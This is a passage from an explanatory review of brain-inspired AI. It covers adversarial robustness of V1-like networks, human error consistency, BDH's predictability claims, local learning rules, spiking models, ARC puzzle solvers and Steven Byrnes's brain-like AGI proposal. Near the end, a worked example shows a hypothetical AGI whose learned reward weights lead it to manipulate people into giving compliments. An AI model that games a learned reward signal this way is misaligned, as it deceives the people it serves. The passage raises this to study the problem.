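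| Network | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model with neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets with weaker noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD attacks, the V1 model did no better than random guessing among ten categories. Su and Kempe still call its robustness genuine because an undefended network scores zero. But both the wavelets and adversarial training did much better.

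The V1 model's advantage over adversarial training in the AutoAttack column is probably misleading. AutoAttack is supposed to be a harder test than PGD, and it was for the adversarially trained network, but all the networks with noise scored higher under AutoAttack. The random noise probably made the attacks less effective, so a better-designed attack would probably do more damage. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the lower of each network's two scores is the better guide. By that measure, adversarial training scores 26.2%, the wavelets 24.8% and the V1 model 9.5%.

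The wavelets somewhat resemble V1, since both pick out edges at particular angles and scales, but nobody fitted the wavelets to animal data. If suitable filters and noise are enough, an engineer can get this kind of stability without knowing much about the monkey brain.

### Matching a later visual area

V1 detects only simple patterns, so a useful resemblance might have to extend further into the visual system. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) reports that bringing a network's representations closer to those in macaque IT makes its behaviour more like people's and its answers more robust to attack. This tests the resemblance argument more directly than VOneNet does,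 because it connects a match in brain activity with both stability and human-like behaviour. The survey describes a related network, trained on both ImageNet and V1 recordings, that tended to focus on the important parts of an image instead of on noise.

Conversely, making a network more robust doesn't seem to make it more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the representations of nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from monkey IT and V4, an intermediate visual area. Adversarial training had made the representations much less similar to those of ordinary networks, but no closer to the monkey brain's. In the VOneNet study, by contrast, adversarially trained networks were among the best at predicting V1. A network can evidently match an early visual area well without matching later areas any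 better than ordinary networks do.

The brain's neurons may also be less stable than the argument assumes. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for measuring how strongly small changes to an image can affect individual recording sites in monkey IT. The method gives a lower bound on this effect, since a better search might find a change with a larger one. The paper concludes that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as the corresponding neurons. If so, copying IT more exactly wouldn't by itself make a network more stable than current methods do. The stability of human vision might depend more on how the brain combines signals from many neurons than on any single neuron.

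### Does a stable network make human mistakes?

A user also needs to know where a network will go wrong. If it fails on the same items as people, the user's own sense of what is difficult becomes a guide. Error consistency measures this with a number called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 80% of a set of images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 76%, then κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts from their accuracies.

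Kappa does not account for which wrong answers are given. If a person mistakes a cat for a fox and the network mistakes it for a toaster, this still counts as agreement. Kappa is also hard to estimate for very accurate systems. Two systems that are each right 99% of the time are expected to agree 98.02% of the time by chance, and each would make only about ten errors on a set of 1,000 images.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, worked around the shortage of errors by creating images on which networks disagree. They paired up four conventional networks that had undergone adversarial training and gave each network in a pair a different target category, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until one network confidently classified the picture as a lion and the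 other as a race car. They made 1,008 pictures this way. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two target categories, so ten people judged each picture.

There were reasons to expect the networks to do well. Pictures optimised to change the output of an adversarially trained network also tend to affect people. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier study that used simpler images for which adversarially trained and ordinary networks gave different outputs. People's responses tended to match those of the adversarially trained network.

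On the pictures made with a given network, though, that network matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what chance would give. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous.

The coin-toss result is less damning than it looks, because the design almost guarantees an average of about 50% across the four networks. The two networks in a pair always disagree, and the person has to choose one of their two answers, so exactly one network matches the person. Individual networks could still have scored far from 50%, with one at 80% and another at 20%, for example. The result shows that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others, but it doesn't show how often they would differ from people on ordinary photographs.

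A better comparison uses networks that weren't used to make the pictures. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more adversarially trained networks, which agreed with people on 67.3% of choices on average, while two people agreed on 81.3%. Someone who predicted one of these networks' choices from their own would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time. The kappa formula can also be applied to these choices, even though the pictures have no correct answer. With an expected agreement of 50%, kappa is about 0.35 between a network and a person and 0.63 between two people.

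These pictures are unusual, designed to make networks disagree, and the study didn't include networks modelled on the brain. But it does show that a network that resists attacks hasn't necessarily learned human categories. VOneNet's designers say their own network comes "nowhere close to human-like behaviour" across the range of real-world circumstances.

### The case for "foreseeable AI"

Extrapolation is harder because it means forecasting what a system will do over a much longer period than anyone has tested. Suppose an AI agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step of a task. It will complete 99% of ten-step tasks, but only about 37% of thousand-step tasks. A tester who ran enough short tasks could measure the failure rate and forecast the success rate on long ones, but the forecast would be right only if the failure rate stayed the same throughout the longer task. If the agent's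 memory gradually filled with irrelevant material, the failure rate might rise and the forecast would be too optimistic.

Kosowski and colleagues hope that BDH, their language model with sparse activity and Hebbian working memory, will lead to a theory that justifies such forecasts. They point out that a system can go beyond its tests by working on a longer task than any it was tested on, or by combining models that were tested only separately. They propose to deal with both cases by building models from a very large number of units that all follow the same kind of local rule. A designer makes such a model larger simply by adding units, whereas a transformer grows in several dimensions that designers can vary separately.

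The idea comes from physics. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bottle of gas, but the pressure is an average over so many molecules that it hardly varies. The average of 100 independent quantities varies about a tenth as much as a single one, and the average of a million varies about a thousandth as much. If language models similarly approached a limit as they grew, a theory of the limit would describe all sufficiently large models of that type, with a known probability of error. Researchers could then use short tests to validate long runs.

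That last step depends on the limit existing in a suitably uniform sense, a condition Kosowski and colleagues state. They present BDH as making such a theory possible and describe guarantees about reasoning over time as the ultimate goal, but they don't offer such a guarantee for BDH. These guarantees would resemble those of "probably approximately correct" learning theory. For example, one might state that, with 95% probability, a model's error rate on a class of tasks is below 1%.

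The results they do prove are narrower. One is that the version of BDH they train on AI chips is equivalent to a network of locally interacting units, the kind the limit argument is about, except for the placement of a normalisation step. Another is that, with n units, the model's attention can distinguish roughly between √n and n facts, depending on how similar the facts are to each other. For a model with 65,536 units, that is about 256 to 65,536 facts, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. This capacity depends on the model encoding the facts suitably. The result doesn't establish that a trained model will do so, or that it will use the facts sensibly over a long task.

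The experiments also give some reason for caution, because BDH's uniform structure wasn't enough to make its behaviour carry over to longer texts. Kosowski and colleagues found that as a text gets longer, the model needs a mechanism that weakens old signals, or noise from old material overwhelms it. With that mechanism, performance improved with longer texts, but the designers had to find and fix the problem by experiment.

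Their merged translation model is a small example of the other difficulty, predicting how separately tested models will behave when combined. Tests of the French and Portuguese copies wouldn't have revealed the merged model's tendency to mix languages. A little further training corrected this, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't help someone trying to predict the model's behavior.

The argument that BDH is readable because a single synapse can track a concept, such as currencies, may also be in tension with the argument that it is predictable because the behaviour of many units averages out. Averages work for a gas because no single molecule has much effect on the whole. If an important decision in BDH depends on a few particular synapses, a theory of averages may not cover it. The theory would have to apply to the behaviour people care about, such as whether an agent stays within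 its instructions, and not just to overall quantities such as the number of active units.

The proposal requires a model that grows in a uniform way, and it doesn't depend much on biology. Kosowski and colleagues mention that conventional feed-forward networks also have a known limit as their layers become infinitely wide, where they behave like a standard statistical model called a Gaussian process. Brain-like units are therefore not the only way to get a limit, though they may make one easier to find for a language model.

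### When reading and predicting come apart

Kosowski and colleagues observe that interpretability gives people an approximate account of what a model is doing now, but not necessarily of where its actions will lead. For example, one arithmetic rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, but starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Mathematicians have not proved that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A small network could carry out one step of this rule, and a person could interpret every unit in it, but the only general way to find out how many steps a run will take is to run it.

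Kosowski and colleagues note that most reasoning models and AI agents, given unlimited size and time, could carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, even with its complete code. So a full account of a network's parts doesn't guarantee that we can predict everything it will do over an unlimited run. It can still support particular predictions, such as the one Gao and colleagues made from their bracket-counting circuit.

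VOneNet's V1 model is one of the easiest parts of any network in this field to interpret, because its designers chose each unit's type and can look up which stripes it responds to most strongly. But the model adds random noise, so even someone who knows every filter can predict its output only as probabilities. The layers after it are as hard to interpret as those of any conventional network.

People are the clearest case of behavior that can be predicted without examining the brain. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choices about 85% of the time, without any neural recordings. Proponents of the resemblance argument hope to predict machines in the same way, but this works between people partly because they share so much experience as well as the same kind of brain.

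Conventional networks can also be predictable without being readable, but in a more limited way. Kosowski and colleagues found that the losses of both BDH and GPT-2-style transformers follow regular curves as the models grow from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. An engineer can use such a curve to estimate a larger model's loss before training it, without knowing what any of its units do. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so the engineer can't use it to predict how the model will answer a particular question.

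## What does biological realism cost in performance?

Few developers will adopt a readable architecture if it makes their systems much weaker or more expensive. The penalties reported so far vary widely and are hard to compare because they are measured differently. Gao and colleagues estimated that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation to reach the same ability. The largest version of MiCRo scored about 3 points below a dense model on exam questions while using similar computation.

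### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two architectures can differ in their training data, their number of parameters, the computation used to train them and the resources needed to run them. A fair comparison keeps as many of these equal as possible and reports the rest. The choice of which to keep equal can change which architecture performs better.

Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*. In backpropagation, each layer needs an error signal from the layer above before it can update. Direct feedback alignment is loosely based on how the brain broadcasts a signal to many cells at once. It sends the output error directly to every layer through fixed random weights, so all the layers can update together. Lin, Fan and colleagues replaced the random weights with small helper networks. Each helper learns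 to predict the right answer from one layer's activity, and that layer is adjusted according to how the prediction would change with its activity.

An image network called ResNet-32 reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, when trained with backpropagation. With the same data and main network, the new method reached 85.4% when the network was divided into four modules and 81.5% with 16. The new method still used backpropagation inside each module.

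If training time matters most, the new method looks better. Its backward pass took an estimated 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 3.45 for backpropagation. But this estimate counts only the slowest layer, because it assumes that every layer has its own hardware and that all of them run at once. The other layers and the helpers still have to run, so training might not use any less electricity. Neither method has an advantage once the network is trained, because the helpers are no longer needed.

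The effect on accuracy also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 categories, an older network called AlexNet did slightly better with the helpers (61.7%) than with backpropagation (61.3%). On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a small vision transformer scored 66.3% with the helpers and 73.6% with backpropagation.

### Why a synapse cannot easily receive the error

Suppose a unit sends signals to two units in the next layer, over connections with weights 0.5 and −2, and those two units have errors of 0.1 and 0.3. If the first unit is an active ReLU, backpropagation gives it an error of

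0.5 × 0.1 + (−2) × 0.3 = −0.55

and changes its incoming weights accordingly. A neuron would have trouble doing this sum. It would need to know the strengths of synapses at the far end of its own output fibre, and it would need the errors of the cells there, although signals normally travel along the fibre in the other direction.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, list two serious objections to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. First, if a separate set of feedback connections carried the errors, those connections would need the same strengths as the forward ones. Second, the errors would have to travel without affecting the activity of the cells they pass through, which is not how known feedback in the brain works.

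Bartunov and colleagues tested several replacements for backpropagation. One, feedback alignment, sends errors back through random weights. Another, target propagation, gives each layer a target pattern of activity. Many of these methods did well on handwritten digits, but they were significantly worse than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers called their results "largely negative" and concluded that none of the methods could effectively train large networks on ImageNet.

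### How predictive coding replaces the error signal

In predictive coding, a theory of how the cortex works, errors change the activity of the units as well as the weights. Each layer predicts the activity of the next. During training, the units first adjust their activity to minimize the prediction errors while the weights stay fixed. Then the weights change to reduce the remaining errors while the activity stays fixed. Both phases reduce the energy, which is half the sum of the squared prediction errors.

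A chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how this works. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden unit starts at 0.5 and the output at 1. Suppose the right answer is 2. The experimenter fixes the output at 2 and lets the hidden activity h settle where it minimises

½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)²

The minimum is at h = 0.9. The hidden unit is now 0.4 above its predicted value, and the output is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 above its predicted value. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the unit it feeds into times the activity of the unit it comes from. That product is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the first weight and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.7 and 2.09, and the output rises from 1 to about 1.46.

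The weight changes in the second phase use only local signals. But while the hidden unit settles, the output error that reaches it is multiplied by 2, the weight of the forward connection. So this form of predictive coding answers one objection to backpropagation, that errors don't affect activity, but it still needs feedback connections that match the forward ones.

### How far these rules have scaled

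In 2025, predictive coding was still a small-scale method. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks with up to 128 layers, far deeper than before, by rescaling the signals so that they didn't vanish or explode between layers. The networks reached about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 89% on small pictures of clothing, but these are easy tasks. A thesis from the same year, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), describes training networks of more than ten layers on data like ImageNet as the main challenge for local learning rules.

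Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network that came close to matching the same network trained by backpropagation. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 13.23% of the test images, compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. Its first guess was wrong for 33.81% of the images, compared with 32.35%. Eight years after the negative results of Bartunov and colleagues, the first-guess gap on ImageNet is down to about one and a half percentage points, at least for this network.

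The main change was to nudge the output, where the example above fixed it at the right answer. They nudged the output slightly towards the answer, let the network settle, nudged it slightly away, let the network settle again, and compared the two states. As the nudge gets smaller, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation, which is probably why the method works well.

Biological realism requires extra computation. In a smaller network, Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about the number of layers. If this holds for the larger network, each training example needs about ten steps for each of two nudges, or 20 in all, and each step involves every layer. A version with a single nudge takes roughly half as long but raised the top-five error to 14.02%. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation*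 (2026) argues that special hardware might settle much faster, while noting that engineers have heavily optimised ordinary chips for backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own settling procedure could run efficiently in hardware.

Rules that pass no error through the network are much further behind. In their survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) found no strictly local rule that matches backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-like language model. The best ImageNet result they list for the forward-forward algorithm is 26.2%, compared with 76.2% for a standard network trained by backpropagation. Their table doesn't include Kerjan and colleagues' predictive coding result, but it wouldn't change the conclusion, because predictive coding still passes errors from layer to layer.

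Methods that relax only the requirement that feedback weights match the forward weights have performed well for years. Weight Mirror, a method from 2019, learns feedback weights that align with the forward ones. Al Mubasher and Awad report its ImageNet error as 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation. Going by these results, replacing exact backpropagation lowers performance a little, while removing the error signal lowers it a lot.

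The brain-like training methods that perform well may not make networks much easier to interpret. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out that networks trained by predictive coding and by backpropagation are equivalent in use, since a single forward pass gives the output of either. The finished network is an ordinary layered one. If predictive coding also updates the weights in nearly the same way as backpropagation, there is little reason to expect the units to have clearer meanings.

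### Spiking networks

Spiking networks copy the brain's units instead of its learning rule. The most common unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a voltage V that rises with its input and leaks away without it. If the resting voltage is zero, the rule is

τ × dV/dt = −V + input

where τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks. When V reaches a threshold, the unit sends a spike and its voltage resets. Take a τ of 10 milliseconds and a threshold of 1. With a constant input of 1.5, the unit fires after about 11 milliseconds, resets and starts again. With an input of 3 it fires after about 4 milliseconds, and with 0.9 it never fires, because the voltage levels off below the threshold.

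Spikes are awkward for backpropagation, which relies on small changes in a weight making small changes in the output. If a unit's voltage peaks at 0.8, below its firing threshold, a slightly stronger connection might raise the peak to 0.81, but the unit would still be silent. The calculated slope is therefore zero, and the weight doesn't improve. At the threshold the output jumps, so the slope is infinite. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network sends real spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the program calculates slopes as if each unit's output followed a smooth curve that is steep near the threshold, so that a unit that almost fired receives a useful correction.

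The best image result in Al Mubasher and Awad's survey is 85.65% on ImageNet, from QKFormer, a spiking transformer with 65 million parameters. They describe this as comparable to modest conventional transformers. The predictive coding network scored far lower, at 66.2%, but the two designs have little in common, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice between realistic units and a realistic learning rule. QKFormer's training also isn't biologically realistic, because it uses surrogate gradients, a form of backpropagation.

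Developers of spiking language models often convert a trained transformer instead of training from scratch. The technical report on SpikingBrain (2025), from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The group started with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, replaced its attention with versions that need less computation, trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, and converted its activations into spike counts. The group reports performance comparable to open transformers, although the smaller model scores below the Qwen model it came from.

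They also report that it starts answering more than 100 times faster when the input is 4 million tokens long. The speedup comes from a form of attention that takes less computation and doesn't need spikes. The spikes could save energy because about 69% of the possible activity is silent, but only on chips that can skip silent units.

The 150 billion tokens used for conversion understate how much training the more biologically realistic model required. They are a small fraction of what the original model learned from, and the original was a conventional network trained by backpropagation. Conversion also gives little reason to expect a more interpretable model, since it aims to preserve what the transformer computes. If a Qwen unit responds to several unrelated concepts, its spiking replacement will probably respond to them too.

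### BDH and the age of its baseline

Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH, the language model with sparse activity and a Hebbian working memory, rivals transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on language and translation, given the same training data and the same number of parameters, from 10 million to 1 billion. This is better evidence than converting a trained transformer can provide, because BDH learns from scratch.

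However, developers have improved the transformer considerably since GPT-2, so a model that matches GPT-2 could still perform worse than a current transformer. Models with equal parameter counts can also differ in computation. BDH reuses the same weights in every layer, whereas a GPT-2-style model has separate weights for each layer. A six-layer BDH model therefore applies most of its parameters six times to every token, and a comparison at equal computation could give a different result.

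### A very cheap puzzle solver

Pathway, the company behind BDH, has since applied the design to visual puzzles. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a 150-million-parameter model on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ stores what it learns from the examples in a recurrent memory, then works on the new grid by repeatedly updating its internal activity, without writing out any reasoning.

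BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public test puzzles, or 29.5%, with up to two attempts at each. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that each puzzle cost $0.00070, based on 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. Leading conventional models score about 98%. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, costs $0.52 per puzzle, about 740 times as much. How good BDH-CQ's result is therefore depends on whether the user has a fixed budget or needs right answers.

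It is fairer to compare BDH-CQ with a cheap model that has a similar score. The paper uses GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, which scores 34.2% at $0.040 per puzzle, and finds BDH-CQ 57 times cheaper. After OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, the ratio fell to 11. But the paper gives a second cost for BDH-CQ, $0.00265 per puzzle for the same 118 solutions, and doesn't explain the difference. At that cost, BDH-CQ is only about 15 times cheaper than Luna at the old price and three times cheaper at the new one. The comparison is also between Pathway's estimated hardware cost and a retail price, which has to cover the seller's other expenses.

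Co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the score without seeing the model's weights. Pathway keeps the model's dimensions, exact update rules and full training recipe secret, so outsiders can't check whether this version has readable synapses like those Kosowski and colleagues described in BDH.

### Does it apply a rule consistently?

Outsiders can still study its behaviour, and Engdahl and colleagues did so in some detail. They used ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles that each have three test grids for the same rule. A solver that has understood the rule should get all three right. BDH-CQ solved 77.9% of the grids but only 59.4% of the complete puzzles:

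| Test grids solved | Number of puzzles |
|---|---|
| All three | 95 |
| Two | 37 |
| One | 15 |
| None | 13 |

If success on each grid were independent, only about 47% of puzzles would have three correct answers, so the model does carry something over from one grid to the next. But of the 374 grids it solved, 89 belonged to puzzles in which it failed at least one other grid, so inferring from a single solved grid that it had the rule would be wrong about a quarter of the time. These figures are probably generous, because the training data included ConceptARC.

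The researchers then wrote new puzzles to find where the model's rules stop working. In one, it had to sort bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with five bars, but it solved 29 of 36 grids with six, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. In another, it had to extend a line to the edge of the grid, and it never failed, even at more than twice the distance in the examples. Both tasks apply a familiar rule to a larger grid or a longer list, and it would be hard to guess which one the model would fail without running the tests.

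BDH-CQ also had difficulty choosing between rules. When a marker in the corner varied but had no effect on the rule, the model solved all 40 puzzles. When the marker determined which of two rules to use, it solved 68 of 120. In another set, the number of markers determined how far to move an object. The model solved 12 of 40 puzzles when the examples had included that number and none of 120 when they hadn't, even when the new number lay between two it had seen. A person who had worked out that two markers mean two steps and four mean four would easily infer that three mean three.

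Better examples removed some of the failures. The model had solved 19 of 24 grids with five nested frames after seeing shallower nesting, and it solved all 24 when one example had five frames. A practical rule for predicting the model is therefore to trust it more when the examples are as complex as the problem. This rule came from testing the model's behaviour, without examining its synapses.

### How much did the hierarchy contribute?

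A good score for a brain-inspired model doesn't show that its brain-like design produced the score. One example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025. Its designers copied an aspect of the brain's large-scale organisation by using a slow recurrent module for planning and a fast module for detail. HRM scored 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which was remarkable for a model with only 27 million parameters.

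In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested which parts of HRM contributed to its score. HRM scored 32% on puzzles its designers had never seen. When the foundation replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came within a few points of HRM's. Most of the benefit came from the training method and from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for further improvement.

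HRM's training makes it hard to compare with other models. As Engdahl and colleagues explain, HRM trains on altered copies of the examples from the puzzles it will be tested on, with a learned label for each puzzle, and then takes a vote among its answers to the altered versions. It can't attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples. The rules allow this, but it makes a small model expensive. According to ARC Prize, HRM costs $1.48 per puzzle, almost three times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores far higher.

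A simpler model soon outperformed HRM. In *Less Is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two-module hierarchy with a single network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. This Tiny Recursive Model scored about 45% on the public puzzles. The useful part of HRM was evidently the repeated revision, which any engineer could add without reference to the brain. BDH-CQ also revises its internal state repeatedly, and its score rose with more revision, from 21% at low effort to 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. To find out what its Hebbian-style memory contributes, someone would have to test BDH-CQ's components separately, as ARC Prize did with HRM.

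### Do more accurate models match the brain less well?

Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found in 2023 that as networks became more accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys (*Performance-Optimized Deep Neural Networks Are Evolving into Worse Models of Inferotemporal Visual Cortex*). The most accurate networks had come to rely on different parts of an image from those that drive the monkeys' neurons. For some years before this, networks that classified photographs better had also predicted activity in the visual cortex better. If that trend had continued, biological realism would eventually have required no loss of performance in vision.

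Accuracy and similarity to the brain may not have to conflict. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of an image as people do, the networks predicted neural responses better without becoming worse classifiers. In 2024, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported that, across hundreds of vision models they had trained, larger models matched human behaviour better, while the match with neural recordings levelled off. But the 2025 study of decision variable correlation again found that more accurate networks resembled the monkeys less.

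Gokce and Schrimpf's finding is the most important one for the resemblance argument, which depends on human-like behaviour. A better neural match may be the wrong goal to sacrifice performance for.

A more realistic learning rule doesn't reliably improve the match to brain activity either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares human brain scans with image networks trained by backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a rule based on the timing of spikes. It uses representational similarity, which measures whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. In a brain area that responds to objects, networks trained by backpropagation, predictive coding and the spike-timing rule all matched the brain better than an untrained network, but they did not differ from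 one another. Feedback alignment gave the worst match in V1.

Lin, Fan and colleagues did find an advantage for their more brain-like rule when they trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared them with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task. Among networks with high accuracy, those that used the helper networks matched the recordings more closely than those trained by backpropagation. But this was one dataset with three training runs, and a good match can mean little. In the comparison of brain scans, an untrained network with random weights matched V1 better than the one trained by backpropagation when the images were full-size.

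## Would general AI built on the brain's learning principles be readable or predictable?

Unlike the networks described so far, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people, doesn't yet exist to be tested, so claims about it have to rest mainly on argument. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, expects developers to reach AGI through a design that learns in broadly the way the brain does. Such a system would also copy the brain's large-scale organisation, but not necessarily its spikes or detailed wiring. Byrnes considers using such a system safely an open technical problem, partly because so much of it would be hard to read.

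### A learner with a built-in teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and much of the striatum. It builds a model of the world from experience, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. Mineault and colleagues report his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by genes. It supplies drives such as hunger, and its reward signals shape what the learning subsystem learns.

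An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this division to explain why animals with similarly built cortices learn such different things. Children attend to faces and young squirrels attend to acorns because their steering subsystems direct them to. The steering subsystem also has its own senses. One of its structures, the superior colliculus, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene.

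But innate senses can't account for everything people find rewarding or painful. Suppose a young researcher makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires, and feels ashamed. "Scientist" is a learned concept, so the steering subsystem can't be wired in advance to the neurons that will represent it. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link learned concepts to innate reactions. Each one receives signals from the learned world model and learns to predict an upcoming action of the steering subsystem, such as causing tears or goosebumps. Connections from inputs that improve the prediction are kept, and the others weaken. For example, a baby laughs at being tickled, which feels slightly dangerous but is safe. An assessor that learned to predict this laughter could later respond to a joke.

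Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a brain can reward itself for meeting a learned standard. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is better or worse than expected while it practises. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre, so a brain may well use many teaching signals at once. Neither finding shows that Thought Assessors exist in the form Byrnes describes. The essay supports the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details", and Byrnes lists checking his neuroscience as an open problem.

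### The part that nobody writes

In such an AGI, programmers would write the learning algorithm and the reward function, but the system would build its own world model. Byrnes expects that model to grow to terabytes or more and to include concepts that people have never thought of and might need years to understand. Its entries would have no labels. Even if one terabyte of it were plain English, reading it at 250 words a minute without a break would take almost 1,300 years, assuming six bytes per word.

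A brain-like AGI would also keep learning while people used it. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a circuit that researchers find today will still be there tomorrow. If a random 1% of the AGI's concepts changed every week, a perfect description would be out of date for about 40% of them after a year.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people can understand how a network learns without understanding what it has learned. This applies to both brain-like AGI and language models, since both are vast and unlabelled. A brain-like AGI therefore has no obvious advantage in readability, and continual learning puts it at a disadvantage. That disadvantage doesn't depend on being brain-like, though, because engineers could let a transformer keep learning, or freeze a brain-like system while people studied it. Freezing it would remove an ability that Byrnes expects AGI to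 need.

The reward function could be much easier to read. Byrnes thinks the circuits behind human drives follow relatively simple rules, and that people could write similar rules for a machine. These rules may not be very simple. A mouse brain study cited in the essay found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. But even 1,000 signals with 20 lines of code each would total 20,000 lines, which a small team could read and check.

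### Why short reward code is not a forecast

A chess program that learns by playing against itself needs only a few lines of reward code: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Anyone who reads them can predict that the program will try to win, but not which move it will make next, because that depends on what it has learned.

Reward code in Byrnes's design would tell a reader even less, because it would depend partly on signals that the system had learned. Suppose designers want an AGI to please people. They give it an innate detector that sends a signal of 1 when someone seems pleased, and a Thought Assessor that learns to predict this signal from two concepts in the world model. One concept, with activity a₁, is "this person is pleased". The other, with activity a₂, is "this person says they are pleased". The assessor predicts w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and after each event it changes each weight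 by

learning rate × (signal − prediction) × activity of that concept

In training, everyone who says they are pleased really is, so both concepts are always active at 1. The two weights then change by equal amounts until they add up to 1. If system A starts with weights of 0.6 and 0, and system B with 0 and 0.6, A ends with 0.8 and 0.2 and B with 0.2 and 0.8.

A and B have the same reward code and the same experience, and both predict the signal perfectly. But when someone falsely claims to be pleased, A's assessor gives 0.2 and B's gives 0.8, a difference nobody could discover by reading the reward code. If each AGI chooses plans according to its assessor, B has a strong reason to extract compliments from people, sincere or not.

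Continual learning might correct B, since the innate detector would send a signal of 0 when it detected that the person wasn't pleased. However, a simple detector that relied on smiles and tone of voice could make the same mistake as B. Designers could also add training examples that distinguish the two concepts, but only if they anticipated the problem.

Byrnes raises a broader version of this difficulty. He thinks of a concept as a web of associations that fit together in familiar cases but can conflict in unfamiliar ones. For example, talking someone out of a devout belief in a false god fits some associations of "helpful" but not others. Byrnes has no good method for making an AGI settle such cases in a way people would endorse, and these are the cases where people would most need to predict what it will do.

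Innate drives also seem to leave much of a person's life undetermined. Mineault and colleagues point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, although they have almost the same genes and presumably very similar drives. Still, nearly everyone avoids pain and seeks some company. We might be able to make general predictions of this kind from an AI's reward code, even if it didn't help much in predicting a particular decision.

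### Can people trust a world model they have not read?

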